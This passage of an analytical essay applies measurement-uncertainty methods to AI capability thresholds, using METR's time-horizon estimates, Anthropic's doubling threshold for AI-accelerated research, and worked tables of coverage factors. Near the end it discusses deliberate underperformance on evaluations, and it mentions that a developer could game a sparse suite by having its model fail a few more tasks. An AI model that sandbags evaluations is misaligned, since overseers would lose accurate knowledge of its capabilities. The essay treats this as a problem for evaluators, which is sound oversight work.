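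Even a perfect comparison would provide little evidence about the confidence level. A bound that held only 80% of the time would probably have passed this check too. Showing with 95% confidence that such bounds hold at least 97.5% of the time would take 119 independent projections without a miss, according to the formula nuclear engineers use to choose their number of simulations. Making that many projections would take about 60 years at two a year.

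It might also have been hard to measure a horizon as long as 13 hours with the original suite. To estimate the longest horizon the suite could measure, METR considered a hypothetical agent that did as well on each task as the best real agent had. The hypothetical agent's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the suspect tasks.

Anthropic's models progressed faster than OpenAI's. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its 50% time horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The 16-hour estimate is above the bound that METR had projected for OpenAI's models as of April 2026.

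The measurement isn't a strict test of that bound, because METR had based the growth rates on OpenAI's models, used a different task suite, and considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The interval also contains both 13 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours, so the measurement doesn't establish that Mythos Preview exceeded either. But it suggests that a bound for one developer can be a poor guide to the whole frontier. A regulator who treated METR's projection as a limit for the industry would have had much less margin than the 97.5% implied.

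METR's later work also casts doubt on the assumption of an unbroken trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) estimated that, from around October 2025, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. If that is right, the trend was already breaking at one of OpenAI's main rivals when METR published its projection.

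### Anthropic's threshold for faster progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, sets a capability threshold for this kind of acceleration. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has dramatically accelerated progress.

The second route requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest rate it achieved over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI, and at double the rate it would otherwise expect. Doubling the rate means making as much progress in one year as in two at the old pace. It must also be "plausible" that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic had already clarified this definition in April, after readers said the earlier wording could be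 clearer.

These definitions make the measurand fairly precise, but "expect" and "plausible" leave the confidence level open. A company might expect something only if it is more likely than not, but call it plausible at a probability of 10%. On that reading, Anthropic needs much less evidence about the cause of the doubling than about the doubling itself.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is the main public figure from METR's review, in which staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees.

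METR also considered other evidence in making its overall estimate of "around twice". On the uncertainty of that estimate, it wrote only that it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) labels this range a "CI", but it has no stated confidence level.

Without a stated confidence level, readers can't work out an interval's standard uncertainty, which they need to calculate a stricter bound. If 1.3 to 3 times the old rate is a 95% interval and the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, the one-sided 99.9% upper bound is 3.8 times the old rate. If it is an 80% interval, the bound is 5.3 times the old rate.

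The missing confidence level matters less when the estimate is at the threshold of 2, because the chance that the true value is above the threshold is then about 50%, however wide the interval. The benchmark figure of 1.9, taken alone, implies a chance of roughly 40%.

The choice of data changes the estimate about as much as the statistical uncertainty does. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's unreleased models also affect the estimate. An earlier estimate was about 1.7, and adding the recent internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who knew only the public models could plausibly have argued that the rate of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump at Mythos.

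In August 2026, before METR published its assessment, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which METR was able to read. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

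A metrologist would call this simple acceptance. Reporting 1.97 as "not yet" 2 ignores the estimate's uncertainty, when the chance that the true value exceeded 2 could have been close to a half. Anthropic believed the figure was too high, which would reduce that chance, but still considered it plausible that it had passed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

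Cotra (2026) was more definite, concluding from METR's public findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

On 9 November, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it declared the threshold met. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about where Anthropic expects its research to go.

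### What should happen when the interval spans the threshold?

An interval from 1.5 to 2.8 doesn't establish whether progress has doubled. Under ISO's rule for suppliers, a developer would have to act as if it had crossed the threshold until better evidence showed otherwise.

The table shows how far below 2 an estimate would have to be to count as below the threshold. It assumes normally distributed errors on a logarithmic scale and the same relative uncertainty as the upper half of METR's benchmark interval.

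| Required confidence that the ratio is below 2 | Highest estimate that passes |
|---|---|
| 50% (simple acceptance) | 2.00 |
| 95% | 1.44 |
| 97.5% | 1.36 |
| 99.9% | 1.09 |

At a 99.9% confidence level, a measured speed-up of 10% would count as a doubling. Whether that is absurd depends on what the developer would have to do in response.

If one of its models crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research, log its AI development comprehensively, test its models' alignment systematically, and publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It commits to delaying development only in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

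A false rejection therefore mostly leads to extra work and scrutiny, so by the cost-ratio rule Anthropic could reasonably take these measures well before the chance of a doubling reached 50%.

Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding versions of the same safeguards, which would allow a graduated response. A developer could also tie the steps to probabilities. For example, a 5% chance of having crossed the threshold might call for outside review, and a 30% chance for full security measures. This would avoid a long argument about whether an estimate of 1.97 meets a threshold of 2.

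Acting on expectation is also useful when progress is fast, because a conclusion based only on current models could be out of date before the next risk report. Anthropic publishes its reports every three to six months, and at double the old pace, six months brings as much progress as a year used to. METR's projection for OpenAI covered the next six months for a similar reason.

But outsiders can't easily check what a company expects. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence it found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. In this case Anthropic's expectation led it to declare the threshold met. Another company with the same evidence could say it expected progress to slow, and nobody outside could show it was wrong.

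### What company frameworks and laws require

None of the main company frameworks or laws sets a numerical confidence level for deciding that a model is below a threshold. Instead, they describe the confidence required in words, and the wording varies between them.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to a guard band. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must include a safety margin when they decide whether a systemic risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the risk's sources, the assessment, and how well safeguards work. The Code's examples include evaluations that don't bring out a model's full abilities, and the past accuracy of similar assessments.

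These are sensible things to include, and past accuracy would be especially useful, since researchers in other sciences discovered heavy tails from this kind of evidence. But the Code doesn't specify how large the margin should be, so one signatory could use k = 1 and another k = 4, and both could call their margin appropriate.

Anthropic's policies have become less like a measurement rule over time. The 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, but it didn't specify the width of this guard band. The 2026 version instead recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic explains that it can't yet give highly specific details of which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

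*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's wording on cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Google DeepMind's threshold if it gives enough help with attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Because OpenAI's wording describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind's describes the resulting harm, the same model could be over one threshold and under the other even if both companies measured it perfectly. Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks.

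Google DeepMind also sets alert thresholds on early-warning tests, which are meant to flag a model before it reaches the level of concern. An alert threshold works like an acceptance limit, but its framework doesn't give the probability that a test will miss a model already above the level of concern.

Developers have sometimes treated unclear results as if the model were over the threshold. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter safeguards because it could not clearly rule out that the model needed them. Two months later, OpenAI applied its "High" safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Both decisions put the burden of proof on the developer, as ISO puts it on a supplier. Both companies acted cautiously without setting a number, and neither said how unlikely it would have to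 be that a model was over the threshold before they could rule it out.

US state laws define the harm but not the required certainty. According to Anterola and colleagues, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and how they assess them, but a developer who used simple acceptance could comply by saying so. Publication would at least let others calculate the cost ratio that the developer's rule implies.

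### Proposals for handling uncertainty

A 2025 University of California, Berkeley paper on intolerable risks calls for more testing when the uncertainty interval overlaps the threshold. This is the two-stage assessment that ISO recommends. The rule still needs a confidence level, because a 99.9% interval overlaps the threshold much more often than a 95% one. It also needs a default while testing continues. If a company is already using the model internally, waiting for more evidence without extra safeguards amounts to treating the model as if it had passed in the meantime.

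Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds that outsiders can audit. For misuse, they propose to measure expected harm. For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year (N), the probability of success (P) and the harm from each success (h):

expected harm = N × P × h.

They then subtract the harm that would occur without AI. Suppose criminals attempt an attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time, and cause $5 million of damage with each success. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If an AI model doubled the attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, expected harm would rise to $300 million, so the model would add $200 million.

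The method also adjusts for how a developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own servers has a multiplier of 1. Restricting access to trusted users lowers the multiplier, and publishing the weights can raise it above 1. With a hypothetical multiplier of 0.3 for trusted users, the example model would add $60 million instead of $200 million.

In principle, an expected-harm limit doesn't need a separate confidence level, because an expected value already weights every possible outcome by its probability. But this is true only if the evaluator includes the uncertainty in N, P and h instead of just multiplying their central values. Suppose each of the three is uncertain by a factor of 5 in either direction at 95% confidence, and the errors are independent and normal on a logarithmic scale. Their product is then uncertain by a factor of 16 at the same confidence level,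 and its expected value is about 2.7 times the product of the central values.

Real inputs may be at least that uncertain. Anterola and colleagues use an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They call their values for attack volumes and success rates illustrative, and they find too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

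For AI that speeds up AI research, the threshold is based on the rate of progress instead of harm. An evaluator measures progress, establishes a baseline trend, and tests whether a new model breaks it. This is close to Anthropic's doubling threshold. Anthropic's case shows that a standard procedure would help most by settling which models and which index to use before anyone takes the measurement. METR's benchmark figure fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models, so without such a rule a developer could compare all the versions and report the lowest.

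Other researchers have tried to assess confidence in a whole safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applied an established assurance method to an argument that a model can't give significant help with cyberattacks. It found that confidence was hard to quantify, but that trying to do so could improve the argument by exposing its weak points.

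High confidence is hard to reach partly because small doubts add up over a long argument, as they did in the collider analysis. To be 99.9% sure of a conclusion that depends on ten independent claims, an evaluator would have to be about 99.99% sure of each one. It would be hard to be that sure of most claims about a new AI model, such as the claim that testers have brought out everything it can do.

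### Judgement and stated levels

One serious argument for relying on qualitative judgement is that much of the best evidence doesn't come as an estimate with a standard uncertainty. METR based its conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the 13-hour bound, but also on reading the model's reasoning and on experience of how earlier agents had failed in practice. Its estimate for Anthropic relied on evidence that it found more informative than the benchmark figure, and a rule that accepted only measured intervals would have excluded that evidence.

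Numbers can also look better supported than they are. The 97.5% in METR's projection applies only within a model of the trend, but readers could easily mistake it for the overall probability of safety. Surveys of expert judgement have the same problem. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence about its AI research risk, and concluded that the results were weak evidence of the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions.

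A fixed confidence level may also encourage gaming. If a developer passes whenever the 97.5th percentile is below the threshold, it can choose the growth model, the task suite or the way of handling cheating that lowers the percentile. A reviewer who uses judgement can object to that choice even if the arithmetic is correct.

These arguments are reasons not to let a number replace judgement, but they don't justify leaving it out. "Plausible" and "strong argument" also express probabilities, but a reader can't tell whether they mean 5% or 40%. For example, Anthropic publicly reported in August that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research, while the private version of its report included a real possibility that it had. If the company had been required to publish its probability that the threshold was already met, the two versions could not have given such different impressions.

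Outsiders especially need that information. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that details about AI and its risks have come primarily from the companies that build it. When the evidence is confidential, a stated probability is one of the few parts of the reasoning a company can disclose without helping its competitors. Reviewers with full access can then say whether they agree with it, and over many evaluations anyone can check how often events that a company considered 5% likely happened.

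Metrologists already report uncertainty based on judgement as Type B evaluations. An AI evaluator could similarly report the measured interval, its own estimate of the probability that the model is over the threshold, and the main reasons the two differ. METR's November assessment nearly did this. It gave a benchmark interval and a wider range for overall progress, and lacked only METR's estimate of how likely the wider range was to contain the true value.

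## How much does the choice change the verdict on a measured AI model?

METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at about 12 hours. Suppose a regulator required stronger safeguards for models with horizons of 40 hours or more. With a plausible set of uncertainties, the upper bound on the model's horizon is about 32 hours at k = 2, so the model passes. If the regulator instead used a one-sided 99.9% confidence level and allowed for how poorly those uncertainties are known, the bound would be about 102 hours and the model would fail.

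The 40-hour threshold is made up for this example. Most of the sizes of the uncertainties come from *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 METR note, and some are judgements.

### Four sources of error

METR assumes that a model's chance of success p falls with the human time t that a task takes, according to a logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.6, about 70 minutes, implies a β of about 0.6. This curve is shallow enough to give the model a one in three chance at a 40-hour task. A small change in the measured success rate on long tasks therefore changes the horizon a lot. If the success rate at 12 hours were 60% instead of 50%, the horizon would double.

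The largest source of error is the sample of tasks. The suite covers lengths from one second to more than 20 hours with about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. Tasks of the same length differ in topic and messiness, so the result depends on which kinds happen to be common at each length. METR estimates this error by repeatedly resampling the task families, tasks and attempts. The error is often a factor of 2 in either direction.

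The choice of curve also matters. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. Those failures make the fitted curve shallower, which moves its 50% point to longer tasks. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. In an earlier note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) explained that a two-parameter curve can't fit the top and bottom of the success curve separately, and that METR had kept the simple form partly so that people could understand it.

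Human task times are noisy too. METR found that 80% of individual timed attempts are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The longest recorded times are probably overestimates, since extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated, and this inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To estimate the effect, METR added more noise to the task times, observed how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This suggested that frontier models' horizons should be about 30% lower, but METR couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%.

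About 15% of the tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Leaving them out changes the horizon by only 5–10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects that the drop mostly reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

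### Corrections and uncertainties

These errors multiply, so they are easier to combine as natural logarithms. Overestimating and underestimating by a factor of 2 then become errors of +0.69 and −0.69, and the squares of independent uncertainty components add. A standard uncertainty of 0.35 on this scale means a factor of about 1.4.

An evaluator should correct for a known bias and include only the uncertainty of the correction in u. METR's last three sources are mostly biases of this kind, and correcting for any of them would lower Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon. But a later reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%, because METR calculates a task's length only from the people who completed it.

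METR's adjustment for noisy task times alone would lower the Opus 4.6 estimate from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. If the allowance for failed attempts multiplies that figure, the result is 10 to 11 hours, close to the original estimate. The example therefore keeps 12 hours and includes the doubt about each correction in the estimate's uncertainty.

| Source | Basis for the figure | Standard uncertainty (log scale) | Degrees of freedom |
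|---|---|---|---|
| Task sample | A factor of 2 as a 95% interval | 0.35 | 4 |
| Choice of curve | A reduction of 0–35%, plus curves METR didn't fit | 0.20 | 2 |
| Human task times | A reduction of 0–60% | 0.25 | 2 |
| Public tasks | A reduction of 0–40% | 0.15 | 2 |

The first figure is 0.69/1.96. The other three start from a flat distribution over the stated range. A reduction of 0–60% covers 0.92 on the log scale, and dividing by √12 gives about 0.26. The same calculation gives 0.15 for public tasks and 0.12 for the choice of curve. The table lists 0.20 for the curve instead, because METR had not yet explored more complex approaches, such as letting a task's difficulty for an AI differ from the time it takes a human.

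The degrees of freedom follow JCGM's rule for judged components. Four degrees of freedom mean that the standard uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 35%, and two mean 50%. More degrees of freedom would be hard to justify, because the factor of 2 is a typical value for many models and the other ranges come from one analyst's trials.

The combined standard uncertainty is

u = √(0.35² + 0.20² + 0.25² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.50,

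and the Welch–Satterthwaite formula gives 9 effective degrees of freedom.

### The verdict under four rules

Adding ku on the log scale multiplies the estimate by e^(ku), so the upper bound is 12 × e^(ku) hours. The last column shows the highest estimate that would pass under each rule.

| Rule | k | Upper bound (hours) | Below 40 hours? | Highest passing estimate (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional factor | 2 | 32 | Yes | 14.8 |
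| 95% two-sided, t-factor | 2.26 | 37 | Yes | 13.0 |
| 99.9% one-sided, normal | 3.09 | 56 | No | 8.6 |
| 99.9% one-sided, t-factor | 4.30 | 102 | No | 4.7 |

The threshold is 2.4 standard uncertainties above the estimate. The chance that the true horizon exceeds the threshold is about 0.8% under a normal distribution and 1.9% under a t-distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The expected-loss rule passes the model if a false acceptance is less than about 130 times as bad as a false rejection under the normal distribution, or 50 times under the t-distribution. In this example, the choice of distribution therefore changes the verdict only for people who put that ratio between 50 and 130. Someone who puts it at 20 would pass the model under either distribution, and someone at 1,000 would fail it.

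The margin can also be expressed as time. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that task lengths have been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, a developer's models would take about five months to get from 14.8 hours to 40, and about eleven months from 4.7 hours. Replacing k = 2 with the strictest rule in the table would therefore require safeguards about six months earlier. A developer would have to weigh the drawbacks of delaying for those months, or of working under safeguards during them, against the lower risk.

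### Changing the uncertainties

The calculation assumes the four errors are independent, which is doubtful. When METR adjusted for noisy task times, its different curves gave much more similar answers, so these two sources of error overlap. If the curve and task-time errors were perfectly correlated, u would be 0.59 and the bound at k = 2 would be 39 hours, just below the threshold. If the public-task error were perfectly correlated with them too, the bound would be 48 hours and the model would fail even at k = 2.

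The public-task component may also count part of the task-sample error twice, because removing some tasks is one way of changing the sample. Leaving it out at k = 2 lowers the bound only from 32 hours to 31.

At 99.9%, the method of calculation makes a much larger difference. If the evaluator counted only the uncertainty from the task sample, the standard uncertainty would fall to 0.35, but with only 4 degrees of freedom k would rise to 7.17, and the bound would be 148 hours instead of 102. Including the other sources of error therefore lowers the bound by about a third, which is the anomaly Ballico found in the Welch–Satterthwaite formula. JCGM's Monte Carlo method, with a t-distribution for each component, gives a bound of more than 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work, which is too high to be useful as a limit on capability. The methods all put the 99.9% bound above 40 hours,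 but at very different values.

Whether to include the task-sample component depends on what the evaluator wants to generalise to. In AI 800-3, a 2026 report on statistical models for AI evaluation, NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the fixed questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is harder to estimate because the benchmark contains only some of those questions. For a statement about METR's suite alone, the task-sample component would disappear, u would fall to 0.35, and the bound at k = 2 would be 24 hours. But a capability threshold concerns dangerous tasks outside the suite, so the component must be included. METR's intervals already include it because METR resamples tasks as well as attempts.

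### Changing the estimate

Changing the analysis can shift the result about as much as raising k from 2 to 3. METR's standard method fits a separate slope β for each AI model, but a single slope shared by all models predicted results on unseen task families better than any alternative METR tested. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the shared slope's advantage over separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. For Opus 4.6, the shared slope gives a horizon of about 8.4 hours.

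Only the estimate changes between rows of the table, with u kept at 0.50. The last row adjusts the published figure using the low end of ErnestScribbler's range for failed attempts.

| Analysis | Estimate (hours) | Bound at k = 2 | Bound at k = 3.09 | Bound at k = 4.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's published estimate | 12.0 | 32 | 56 | 102 |
| Same slope for all models | 8.4 | 23 | 39 | 71 |
| Adjusted for noisy task times | 7.6 | 21 | 36 | 65 |
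| Private tasks only | 7.2 | 19 | 33 | 61 |
| Adjusted for failed human attempts | 15.4 | 42 | 71 | 130 |

Any of the three downward adjustments would let the model pass at the normal 99.9% level, and the upward one would make it fail at k = 2. Only the strictest rule gives the same verdict under every analysis. Each analysis is defensible, so the decision rule has to specify one in advance.

Nguyen and Fithian then fit more flexible curves, which predicted unseen results even better. These curves mostly changed the estimates for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, they nearly matched the shared-slope curve. That is reassuring about curve shape within the current range of tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to expect the relationship between human time and difficulty to stay the same for longer tasks.

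They also found that repeated attempts at the same task provide less information than they seem to. If the attempts were independent given the fitted success rates, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. A model that has solved a task five times will probably solve it a sixth time, so extra runs do little to reduce u, and adding new tasks is more useful.

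ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis carried the uncertainty in human times through to the final result and found that this widened the confidence intervals by 14%. If the same widening applies on a log scale to the 0.35 for the task sample, it implies an extra component of about 0.19. The budget's figure of 0.25 is somewhat more cautious.

A shared error in the human times would matter more. People differ greatly in how fast they complete the same task, and if all the recorded times were off by that spread in the same direction, horizons would move up or down by a factor of 2.3. The horizon for Opus 4.6 could then be anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours. If the estimate were 28 hours with the same u, the chance that the true horizon is above 40 hours would be over 20%.

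The effect of this error depends on how the regulator set the 40-hour threshold. If the regulator timed the same kind of contractors under the same conditions, an error that lengthens all the times by the same factor would also lengthen the threshold, and the comparison would still be valid. The error would not cancel if the threshold came from how long a real attack takes experienced hackers. METR thinks its times are probably longer than a professional would need in their own job, because the contractors start with little background on the task.

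The growth rate is much less sensitive than the horizons. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, although it could change more if METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, a possibility that remains untested. Measurements good enough to show a trend may therefore still be too uncertain to place one model below a fixed limit.

### METR's own interval for Opus 4.6

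The budget used METR's typical factor of 2 for the task sample, but METR's published interval for Opus 4.6 is much wider, from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its upper end is above the made-up threshold, so the model fails at k = 1.96 even without the other three sources of uncertainty.

On a log scale, the lower half of that interval corresponds to a standard uncertainty of 0.42 and the upper half to 0.87. If 0.87 replaces 0.35 in the budget, u becomes 0.94 and the bound at k = 2 rises from 32 hours to 78. The model would pass only with a coverage factor below about 1.3. An evaluator might thus get the 32-hour bound from a suite that measured Opus 4.6 as well as the current suite measures weaker models.

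The interval is lopsided because the suite has so few tasks that the model can't do. Cotra reports that it contained 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Failures on the longest tasks bring the fitted curve down to 50%. If a resample leaves out several of those failures, the curve's 50% point can land far beyond 30 hours, where there are no tasks. Extra failures move the 50% point down into a range with plenty of tasks, which limit how far it can fall.

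A larger k doesn't help when a test is nearly too easy for the model. The margin ku is meaningful only if a more capable model would score noticeably higher. Near the top of the suite, models with true horizons of 50 and 500 hours might both solve almost everything and get nearly the same score. If a model solved every task, the data would fit any sufficiently long horizon, so there would be no finite upper bound for any k. The evaluator could then report only that the test is too easy. If the rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, the model would fail, as would any other model that does well on the suite, even if it was far below the danger level.

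The made-up threshold of 40 hours is longer than any task in the suite, so even a perfect score would provide little evidence of whether a model is above or below it.

### What more long tasks achieved

Better measurement can reduce the uncertainty. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the suite, increased the number of tasks of 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. For Claude Opus 4.5, the model before Opus 4.6, the upper end of the 95% interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

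| Suite | Estimate for Opus 4.5 | 95% interval | 99.9% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours | 50 hours |
| Time Horizon 1.1 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours | 20 hours |

The last column extends the upper half of each interval by assuming a normal distribution on the log scale, and ignores the other sources of error. With a 40-hour threshold and 99.9% confidence, Opus 4.5 would have failed using the original suite and passed using the new one, even though its estimate went up. The uncertainty also fell more than it would have if it were inversely proportional to the square root of the number of long tasks, presumably because the new tasks filled a range where METR had been extrapolating.

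The benefit was short-lived. METR published the new suite on 29 January and added Opus 4.6 on 20 February, and the upper end of that model's interval was 5.5 times the estimate. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

The new long tasks had weaknesses as well. People had successfully completed only 5 of the 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest. Changing the suite also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. A regulator that had set a threshold using the original suite would need to recalculate it for the new one.

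*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), which reanalyzes METR's data, points out that the two versions share 155 tasks. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in one of those tasks would affect both.

A test with few tasks at the relevant length is also easier to influence. *How to game the METR plot* notes that the original suite had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the leading models at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. A developer that wanted a low result could exploit the same sensitivity by having its model fail one or two more tasks.

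METR's November 2026 suite extended the range again. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That length is close to the made-up threshold, so such a model would fail at any positive k.

The new suite also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, Newsroom America reports, AI models had to design new evaluations for METR, whose staff considered none of the designs useful. A single horizon summarises a model less well when the model does well on checkable tasks but poorly on those that need judgement. The title of Kinniment and colleagues' announcement describes the capabilities relevant to AI research as "getting harder to measure".

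### What the budget leaves out

All four components describe how well METR measured what the model did in its tests, but not how much more the model could have done. With u = 0.50, the bound at k = 2 would reach 40 hours if the estimate were 23% higher. A fairly small shortfall in elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, would therefore reverse the verdict.

METR takes several steps to prevent such a shortfall. Before the main test, it fixes failures unrelated to ability and tries different scaffolds on a separate set of tasks. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. After the test, METR checks whether the model had a large enough text budget. It also compared two sets of evaluation software on the original tasks. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the first and 6.0 minutes with the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes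 with the first and 164 minutes with the second. The estimates differed by more than 23% for two of the five models, though some of that was random variation between runs. On the new suite, the differences were very small for the three models METR checked. Because METR set up both versions, the comparison doesn't measure how much a determined attacker with months to experiment might add to a model's horizon.

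An evaluator could correct for ordinary elicitation error and account for the uncertainty in that correction. For instance, if later scaffolds typically raised a model's horizon by 30%, the evaluator could multiply the estimate by 1.3 and add an uncertainty component for the variation between models. The 12-hour estimate would become 15.6 hours, and the upper bound at k = 2 would exceed 40 hours even before adding that component.

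Deliberate underperformance doesn't fit into the budget in this way, because there is no typical factor to correct for and no sensible standard uncertainty to assign. Like the chance of a flawed analysis, it needs a separate probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model is deliberately underperforming and, if it is, a 50% chance that its true capability is above the threshold. That would add 0.5 percentage points to the risk of a false acceptance, raising the total from 1.9% to about 2.4%. No score, however low, could bring the total down to 0.1%, so the evaluator would need other evidence that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

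The type of task could matter more than everything in the uncertainty budget. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares 80% horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google found in their internal work. The benchmark-based horizons were 33 and 41 times as long. On the other hand, Cotra judged in March 2026 that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified software tasks, when the best measured horizon was 12 hours.

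Each comparison involves a different measurand, so neither is a measurement error in the usual sense. METR's figure may greatly overstate what a model can do if the dangerous task is messy and hard to check, but it may be several times too low if the task resembles a precisely specified programming job, where the model can test its own work and try again. A regulator would have to decide which kind of task the 40 hours refers to before adding an uncertainty component for this difference.
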